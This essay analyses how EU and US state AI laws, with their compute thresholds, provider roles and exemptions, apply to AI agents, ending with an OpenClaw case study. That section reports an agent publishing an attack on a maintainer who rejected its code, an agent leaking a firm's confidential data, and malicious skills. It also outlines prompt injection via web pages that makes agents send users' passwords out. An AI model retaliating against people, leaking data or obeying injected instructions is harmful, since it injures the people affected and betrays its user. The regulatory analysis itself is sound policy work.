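Under the EU AI Act, the duties for a system depend mainly on its intended purpose. The same software is "high-risk" if it is intended for ranking job applicants but not if it is intended for ranking holiday photographs. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the European safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, and that product needs an outside assessment. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider has to manage its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that it is accurate and secure.

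Whether these duties apply depends heavily on what the provider says the system is for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features for convenience or efficiency do not count. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever purpose the provider gives it. The provider of a system with a use listed in Annex III can also conclude that the system poses no significant risk, but it must then record its reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database.

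None of the main high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities in time. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It also took machinery out of this part of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by 2 August 2028.

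Systems already on the market at those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells a single unit in time, it can go on selling others of the same type and model. An agent that screens job applicants could go on sale in November 2027 and escape the high-risk rules until its design changed significantly. If its maker updates it every few weeks, the exemption may not last long. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

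Other duties for systems already apply. The Act has banned certain manipulative and exploitative systems since February 2025, and since August 2026 it has required transparency from systems that interact with people or generate content. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent or sexual material involving children. The Act usually relies on a system's purpose, but this ban also covers a system built for something else if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Legislators could write a similar test for agents, based on what a system can foreseeably do, but they would have to name the harm as precisely as this ban does.

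The Omnibus also made supervision depend on who developed the system and the model inside it. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems, and they keep some systems regardless of who developed them, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts. Two similar agents that use the same model can therefore have different supervisors if the model's developer built one and a customer built the other.

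### When a customer becomes the provider of a model

Many companies fine-tune a model after buying access to it, which means they retrain it, for instance on their own customer records. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider, responsible for a model of its own, only in exceptional circumstances, when the retraining uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

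Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, one third of which is 10^25. A software company fine-tunes the model on records of customer complaints, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the original. The developer remains the model's only provider. If the company had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40 per cent, it would have become the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that even then, the company's duties would cover only the modification.

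Suppose instead that the company leaves the model alone and builds an agent around it to resolve complaints. It has done no training, so its share is zero, however long it runs the agent. The guideline measures changes to the model and doesn't count the agent built around it.

The relative measure also gives odd results when the amounts of training are compared. A company that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to further train the large model in this example has used 30 per cent of the model's original training compute. It is not a provider, although that is almost enough compute to train a model with presumed systemic risk from scratch. Another company might use 5 × 10^22 FLOP on a small model that originally took 1.2 × 10^23. That is 42 per cent, so this company becomes a provider with 1/180 of the compute the first one used.

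The one-third test applies only to downstream companies. Orrick notes that any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer cannot shed its duties by retraining a model and renaming it. These rules come from guidelines that do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

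### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, classifies developers first by the models they train and then by their revenue. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

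Revenue matters only for companies that meet the model test. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has only the basic duties, while a company with $2 billion in revenue and the same model has the full set. If the larger company's best model took 5 × 10^25 operations, the company would have no duties under the law, however many agents it sold, even though that model would be above the European threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding the full set of duties by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries, the kind of legal restructuring that banks used, but it doesn't address a company that gets more capability out of a smaller model.

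The basic duties are to publish a short transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, to report serious safety incidents and to make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers all the company's frontier models, including those it only uses internally. It must explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, when it brings in outside assessors, how it secures unreleased models and how its managers make sure this happens. The law applies to a company because of the compute used to train a model, but many of the duties concern how the company runs itself.

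Those duties also require a large developer to consider what its model might do as an agent. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be theft or murder if a person did it. A company that supplies an agent's tools has no such duty unless it is also a frontier developer. The law counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, but its definition of a developer appears to require that the developer used that much computing power itself, so a customer who lightly retrains a frontier model is probably not covered.

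California's legislature first considered a wider and more flexible law. A State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and removed both independent audits and a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. This is a weak safeguard against proxy drift, because the legislature has to pass a new law for each change. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

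New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the original act defined a large developer by its computing, while the amended version uses California's revenue test. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

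New York still goes further in some respects. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners. The developer must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The supervisor will be a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office does not have to approve the model, so the filing resembles a registration more than a bank charter.

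Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Act has the same two tests and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant further step. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law and examines the developer's internal controls (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor does not have to test the models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

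Federal policy has so far been hostile to such laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and both New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the three state laws essentially a national framework that had arisen without federal action. Each law does, however, allow a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, once the state has approved that rule for this purpose.

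### The triggers compared

| Rule | Trigger | Duty-bearer | When the duty arises | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Wide range of abilities; in practice, over 10^23 FLOP and output in language, images or video | Provider of the model | When the model goes on the EU market | Technical documentation, on request |
| EU, model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Provider of the model | On reaching the threshold, or on designation | Notification, serious incident reports, documentation on request |
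| EU, high-risk system | Intended purpose, or a safety role in a listed product | Mainly the provider of the system | Before the system goes on the market or into service, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Entry in a database for most Annex III uses, serious incident reports, documentation on request |
| California, SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developer of the model | On releasing a model or discovering an incident; for large developers, also continuously | Incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use |
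| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Developer of the model | Same as California; large developers must also file before they develop, deploy or operate a model | Incident reports within 72 hours, ownership statement, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Developer of the model | Same as New York, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report |

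The last column omits what developers publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California's transparency reports go on the developer's website, while the AI Act directs similar information to regulators. California officials can read these reports but have no list of the products that other companies have built on the models. European regulators will have a database of high-risk systems, but it will leave out most agents with an ordinary commercial purpose.

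### The Commission's position on agents

The AI Act does not define an AI agent, and the European Commission argues that it doesn't need to. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and because it usually also has an interface, the whole agent is an AI system. The Commission concludes that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the rules for both therefore apply.

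On this reading, the Act applies to agents even though it never mentions them. A company cannot sell an agent that manipulates people in a way the Act prohibits. An agent that talks to customers has to meet the transparency rules, and one that screens job applicants will be high-risk from December 2027. Developers of models with systemic risk also have to cover the ways customers might use those models as agents in their risk management.

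Even when a system meets the Act's definitions, how much anyone has to do about it depends on the triggers. The retailer's agent, which orders and pays for stock, is an AI system, so the definitions cover it. Its model has a provider, who may have met every duty. The retailer did no training, so it is far below the one-third threshold, and Annex III does not list restocking shelves. The Act therefore does not require anyone to find out whether this agent can be trusted with a payment account. This is consistent with the Commission's statement, which is about which definitions apply and does not claim that the attached duties are enough. The statement also does not settle who the provider is when several companies supply parts of one agent.

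The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and promises to keep watching, and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The amended Act now mentions "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, under code AIH 0401, which is for emerging technologies that no other code covers. Organisations that want to assess high-risk systems use the annex's codes to show which technologies they are competent to examine. An agent that is already high-risk may need an assessor with that code, but the code does not make any agent high-risk.

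## How can an agent gain capability when its model has not changed?

An agent's success at a task depends on its model, how much computation the model may use while it works, and the software around it. The compute thresholds in European and American law count only the computation used to train the model. A company can therefore make an agent much better without raising that count. Developers can also improve the model itself with kinds of training that barely raise the count.

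Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) described the problem early, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain on the same test. Most of the techniques they surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. A fivefold gain would let a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP do a task as well as one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The techniques have changed a good deal since 2023, and the figures applied only to particular tests.

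### More computation at the time of use

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. An agent's user can also let the scaffold's loop run for more turns.

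OpenAI's o1 made this approach widely known in 2024. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test. These gains come from both extra training and extra thinking time, so they don't show what thinking time alone would have achieved.

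The legal count covers training but not thinking time, and adding thinking time would not obviously help. As a rough rule, a model needs two operations per parameter to write each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens on a task therefore uses 10^16 FLOP. If training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the task adds about one part in 800 million, and letting the model think a hundred times longer would still barely change the total. Counting all use by all users would also be a poor measure, because a weak but popular model would eventually pass any threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar objection when they discuss models that might keep learning after release.

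### Tools and scaffolds

Tools let an agent do things that its model does badly or cannot do. A model that makes arithmetic errors can write a short program and have the scaffold run it, and a model whose training data ended last year can search the web. A coding agent can also run its own program, read any error messages and correct the code, which a model answering a single question cannot do.

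Epoch AI compares o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, with and without tools. The version with tools does significantly better with the same training compute. Epoch also cites a commercial product, Claude Code, in which Anthropic makes its Claude model a far more capable programming assistant by giving it access to outside tools and databases. Part of the advantage comes from training, because developers now train models to use tools. Epoch warns that the gap between a model on its own and the same model in a well-designed system could widen as system design improves.

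### One model, ten attempts

Suppose a software company uses a language model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the model succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts to fix a certain kind of bug. The company then writes a scaffold that runs ten copies of the model at once, tests each proposed fix and keeps one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the agent succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. If the scaffold also shows each copy its error messages, and this raises the success rate of a single attempt to 30 per cent, the agent succeeds about 97 per cent of the time.

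This calculation is optimistic because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model could always repair a fifth of the faults and never the rest, ten attempts would do no better than one. The company also needs a reliable test of which attempts worked. Programmers have tests for much of their work, and a hacker can usually see whether an attack got in. The retailer whose agent restocks shelves has no quick way to check whether the agent chose the right supplier, and it would not be practical to have ten copies each place an order and then keep only the best one.

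The company's legal position never changes. The model remains below the European and American thresholds, the company has done no training, and Annex III does not list software repair. If the model had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, its developer would have had to assess systemic risks in Europe, but the higher success rate would still not create any new duty for the company.

Several models can also divide a task or check one another's work. Good measurements of how much this helps are hard to find, because developers often change several things at once. When Anthropic added a second AI as chief executive of its AI-run vending business, the business did better, but Anthropic had also replaced the models and improved the oversight tools.

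### Small amounts of training with large effects

Fine-tuning does change a model, but it may use so little compute that the law treats the result as the same model. The largest measured gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise its scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero this way. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 10 to 71 per cent after 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning used about one-fifth as much compute as pretraining.

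One-fifth is below the one-third threshold at which a European customer becomes the provider of a modified model. A customer that retrained a model as heavily as DeepSeek did would therefore have no duties as a model provider. Most customers could not repeat DeepSeek's result, because they would need thousands of suitable problems and a reliable way to score the answers. DeepSeek also started from a model that had only been pretrained, while the models customers buy have usually already had much of this further training.

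When the original developer does the training, the European and Californian compute counts include it, but they give every operation equal weight. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training added less than 10 per cent to the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have barely changed the scores. With the reasoning training, the score on the hardest mathematics problems nearly doubled.

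Ball and Ramakrishnan use o1-mini, a smaller model from the same family, to show how early this affected lawmaking. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold.

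GPT-5 is the clearest case of a whole product line moving in this direction. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI had concentrated on reasoning training for a smaller model. By Epoch's rough estimate, such methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and keep the same performance. A developer spending $2 million on later training could cut its pretraining budget from $200 million to $20 million. The American and European compute thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

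Epoch's figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute overall to develop GPT-5, because it ran more experiments. Epoch attributes the choice of a smaller model to competition and lack of time and doesn't mention regulation, so this is a case of proxy drift.

### Computation that the count leaves out

Distillation moves ability from a large model into a small one. The "student" model learns to imitate the intermediate outputs of its "teacher", and learns more per operation this way than from ordinary text. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI reports that current policies typically count the student's training compute but not the teacher's.

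If DistilBERT's ratio held for a teacher that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the student would need only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the American and European thresholds. That is a big assumption, because DistilBERT was a small model for narrow language tasks, and today's general-purpose models may not compress as well.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Epoch notes that the AI Act counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data, while President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning often needs another model to score the answers, and Epoch finds that regulators' counts omit the compute used to build that model.

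Lawmakers could add these items, but for each one they would have to decide where training begins and ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run twice if it fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy. They also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. If two states answered such questions differently, a model could fall under one state's law but not the other's.

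The uncertainty also makes it easier for developers to avoid oversight deliberately. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops held in 2023, expected that strict requirements tied to compute would encourage creative accounting. They compared this with a US rule requiring banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

### What is known about the models of 2026

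Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total. Developers usually keep their training compute secret. OpenAI has since published how well its models up to GPT-6.2 Astra predict text, but those results don't show how much compute the models took to train. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

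In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability (statement in Chinese in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, says the total includes later training as well as pretraining. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

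Even with those exceptions, some of the most capable models of 2026 are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's biggest models may well make it a large frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a framework or transparency reports for its smaller ones. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also mentioned an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that fell outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold.

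Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. A lower threshold would restore some of the lost coverage but also bring in many more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such a broad rule would use up regulators' limited attention on models no longer near the frontier. And if methods keep improving, a 10^25 threshold will lose coverage as the 10^26 one did. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

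### Would another measure of the model work better?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Unlike a FLOP count, this measure reflects better methods as well as more compute. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

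OpenAI's older models show how much that matters. The capability scores below are from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and 机器之心 reports both sets of figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Each has a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

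Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate, because a developer could make it look worse without harming the finished product, and customers would not notice. A capability score is harder to game, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it to lower the score. It also reflects the training that loss leaves out. But it still depends on the tools and thinking time that testers allow, so it doesn't measure what a customer's agent can do with more of either.

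### How far testing the model can reach

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny, and that evaluations should then inform the choice of precautions. The threshold can be crude because the evaluations follow it. Epoch AI also defends thresholds, despite its own criticisms, because companies know roughly how much compute they will use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still come from the largest compute budgets. On this view, it matters little that a scaffold adds no training compute, because the best agents run on models that regulators already cover.

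This reply is stronger in Europe, where the threshold is lower and the required tests cover agents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Code requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them in ways that bring out their capabilities in practice, including with tools and scaffolds. Developers must examine both how a model answers single questions and what it does over a long series of actions.

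The Code names four risks that every such developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators take part in the assessment. The developer must also allow a safety margin for later gains in capability, monitor the model after release, and restrict or withhold it if the risk is unacceptable. A developer that follows the Code properly should therefore discover many of the dangerous things that customers could do with the model by adding ordinary tools.

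But the developer has to guess what customers will build and how much they will spend. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who allows ten attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success, while a user who pays for a thousand is almost certain to get one. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only with a particular agent design, set of tools and working environment. The safety margin helps only if it also covers scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

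The Code also concerns large-scale harm. An agent that wastes a retailer's money or deletes a company's files will rarely pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, so a developer can comply fully with the Code without finding out how often its agents cause such harm.

These tests don't cover capability at all when it comes from a model below the threshold. In Europe this could be a distilled model, or a small one that a customer has fine-tuned and runs many times over, unless the Commission designates the model. The American laws also leave out some models that were at the frontier when they were released. Above the European threshold, the developer has to test the model, perhaps with a scaffold much like the customer's. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test the agent that the customer runs, unless the agent has a high-risk use.

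## Who answers for an agent built on another company's model?

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for an agent among three roles. The model provider develops the model and places it on the market, the system provider does the same for the finished agent, and the deployer uses the agent under its own authority. One company can hold several roles. A retailer that builds an agent to restock its shelves is probably both the system provider and the deployer, because it makes the agent and puts it into service for its own use.

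This division works if every role is filled by someone who can find out what the others have done. With OpenClaw, a free agent program that spread around the world in early 2026, some roles may be empty.

### How OpenClaw works and how far it spread

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025. It is a scaffold that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It usually relies on another company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. It can read files, control a web browser and remember earlier work. Users extend it with "skills", which are files of instructions and code. Many come from strangers who upload them to ClawHub, a public marketplace.

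By late March 2026 OpenClaw had more than 325,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the software site GitHub, according to Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU’s Industrial Dilemma* (2026). In April the project claimed more than three million users, Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports. Neither figure shows how many people use OpenClaw regularly. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies exposed on the internet, many with default settings. The scan counted installed copies but missed those whose owners had shielded them.

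Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenClaw moved to an independent foundation. A regulator looking for the company behind OpenClaw would find that foundation rather than an ordinary software business.

### One agent and five parties

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper in Rotterdam installs OpenClaw on her laptop and connects it to Claude. She adds an invoice-sorting skill from ClawHub and lets the agent read her email, which contains her clients' records.

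Anthropic, as the model's provider, has the clearest duties. One is to inform the companies that build on the model, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model developer might offer only general caveats, and that those companies have few formal ways to demand more.

The OpenClaw project wrote the scaffold, so it looks like the provider of the system. But under the Act, a system is placed on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it is free, and a hobby project may not be a commercial activity. Article 2(12) also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or have to meet its transparency rules. If the bookkeeper's agent writes to her clients, probably only the transparency rules apply to the project, and they require the provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

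That could change if OpenClaw counts as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other documents point to such uses. On this reading, the makers of an all-purpose assistant could face the full set of duties from December 2027 because they did not rule out uses such as screening job applicants.

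Whoever wrote the invoice skill has hardly any duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that companies supplying an agent's tools are neither model providers nor system providers. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the provider and its suppliers, and the AI Office may draft voluntary terms for those contracts. But someone who uploads a skill to ClawHub has no contract with anyone in this chain.

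The bookkeeper is a deployer because she uses the agent for work. The Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. She has few duties unless the agent is high-risk, in which case she must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent and keep its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a light burden for the party with perhaps the most control over how an agent behaves in practice.

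Her clients have no duties, though they have the most to lose. They can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue, so they have to seek compensation under other laws.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The messages, files and emails that OpenClaw sends to the model | How the model behaves and who may use it |
| OpenClaw project | Its own code and the faults people report, but normally not what users do with it | Default settings, permissions and updates |
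| Author of the skill | What the skill really does | The skill |
| Bookkeeper | The agent's messages and results, and its logs if she keeps them | Tools, permissions, the computer it runs on, and whether it runs at all |
| Her clients | Usually only the outcome | Whether they send her their records |

Some entries depend on settings that few users will examine. By default, OpenClaw saves its logs in a folder that the computer clears at every restart, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. If the bookkeeper chose a model that runs on her own laptop, the model's developer would see none of its activity and could not cut off her access.

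Adapting a system can also change a company's role. A recruitment agency that adapts a general-purpose system to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Since the Digital Omnibus amended Article 25(2), the original provider has had to give such a company technical documentation, an explanation of known failures and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. A well-drafted exclusion could therefore keep the original provider out of the high-risk category and also free it from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion.

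### What went wrong with OpenClaw

In February 2026, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected a contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*).

In another incident, an agent published confidential material without any apparent malfunction. Lukasz Olejnik runs a website where AI agents publish assessments of current events. His *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an OpenClaw agent that apparently also had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal intelligence platform. The agent found relevant material there, credited the source correctly and published it, as it was designed to do.

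Criminals have used the marketplace too. IMDA reports that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and contained software that steals data from Apple computers. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw. Over 100 were rated "high" severity, and more than 10 were rated "critical", the rating for flaws that could let a remote attacker take over the system.

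These counts measure opportunities for harm, not how many people lost money or data, and the project has fixed many of the flaws. The two published texts are better evidence of actual harm, although each describes a single incident. In both, the damage came from what an agent did with access somebody had given it, which a test of the underlying model alone could easily miss.

### Duties to prevent misuse

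Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish people who use their own agents to do harm from attackers who hijack somebody else's. They find that the Act's most specific duties to guard against both fall on the developers of models with systemic risk. Providers of high-risk agents have only general duties on security and foreseeable misuse, which do not apply to other agents.

Developers have the most power over some dangers because they decide when to release a capability and who can use it. Stopping a model from reproducing private training data is also more reliable than asking every agent builder to filter its output. But the usual safeguards in a model work best against a single harmful request. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it collects its user's passwords and sends them to a server. This may look to the model like a series of ordinary steps that the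 bookkeeper might legitimately ask for, such as opening a file, copying some text and contacting an address.

The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, and its examples include corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Gardhouse and colleagues think these examples fit agents poorly, though they accept that the general requirement is broad enough to cover many attacks on agents. For OpenClaw, the wording of the examples matters less than the fact that the requirement applies only to high-risk systems.

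Security advice for agents often recommends controls outside the model. IMDA recommends running the off switch, the limits on outgoing connections and the logging in a separate part of the system that the agent cannot alter. It also advises organisations to enforce human approval in software, because an agent may "forget" an instruction to ask first. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise places control of an agent's privileges outside the model. Only the scaffold's author and the person who runs the agent can build such controls, and the Act requires little of either unless the agent is high-risk.

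Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are spread across so many parties that none of them sees the whole risk or answers for it. This also weakens incident reporting, because providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their model or system, and that is hard when a model, a skill and a carelessly granted permission together caused the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies must already supply.

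### How the Netherlands, Singapore and China responded

The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February 2026 against using OpenClaw and similar agents on computers that hold confidential data. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* reports that the authority found about a fifth of plug-ins appeared to contain malware. The authority also asked parents to check whether their children had installed such an agent. It called for confirmation at the European level that the AI Act covers these agents, so that regulators can keep unsafe ones off the market.

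By May the European Commission had stated in its official guidance that the AI Act's existing definitions cover agents. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note, presents this as confirmation that the Act fully covers them. But an authority can hardly remove a product for breaking requirements that do not apply to it. National authorities can also investigate AI systems that present a risk and, under certain conditions, ask other companies to cut the connections through which people reach them. That would be a strong power if used against OpenClaw's links to commercial models, but the open-source exemption makes it doubtful that authorities have it here.

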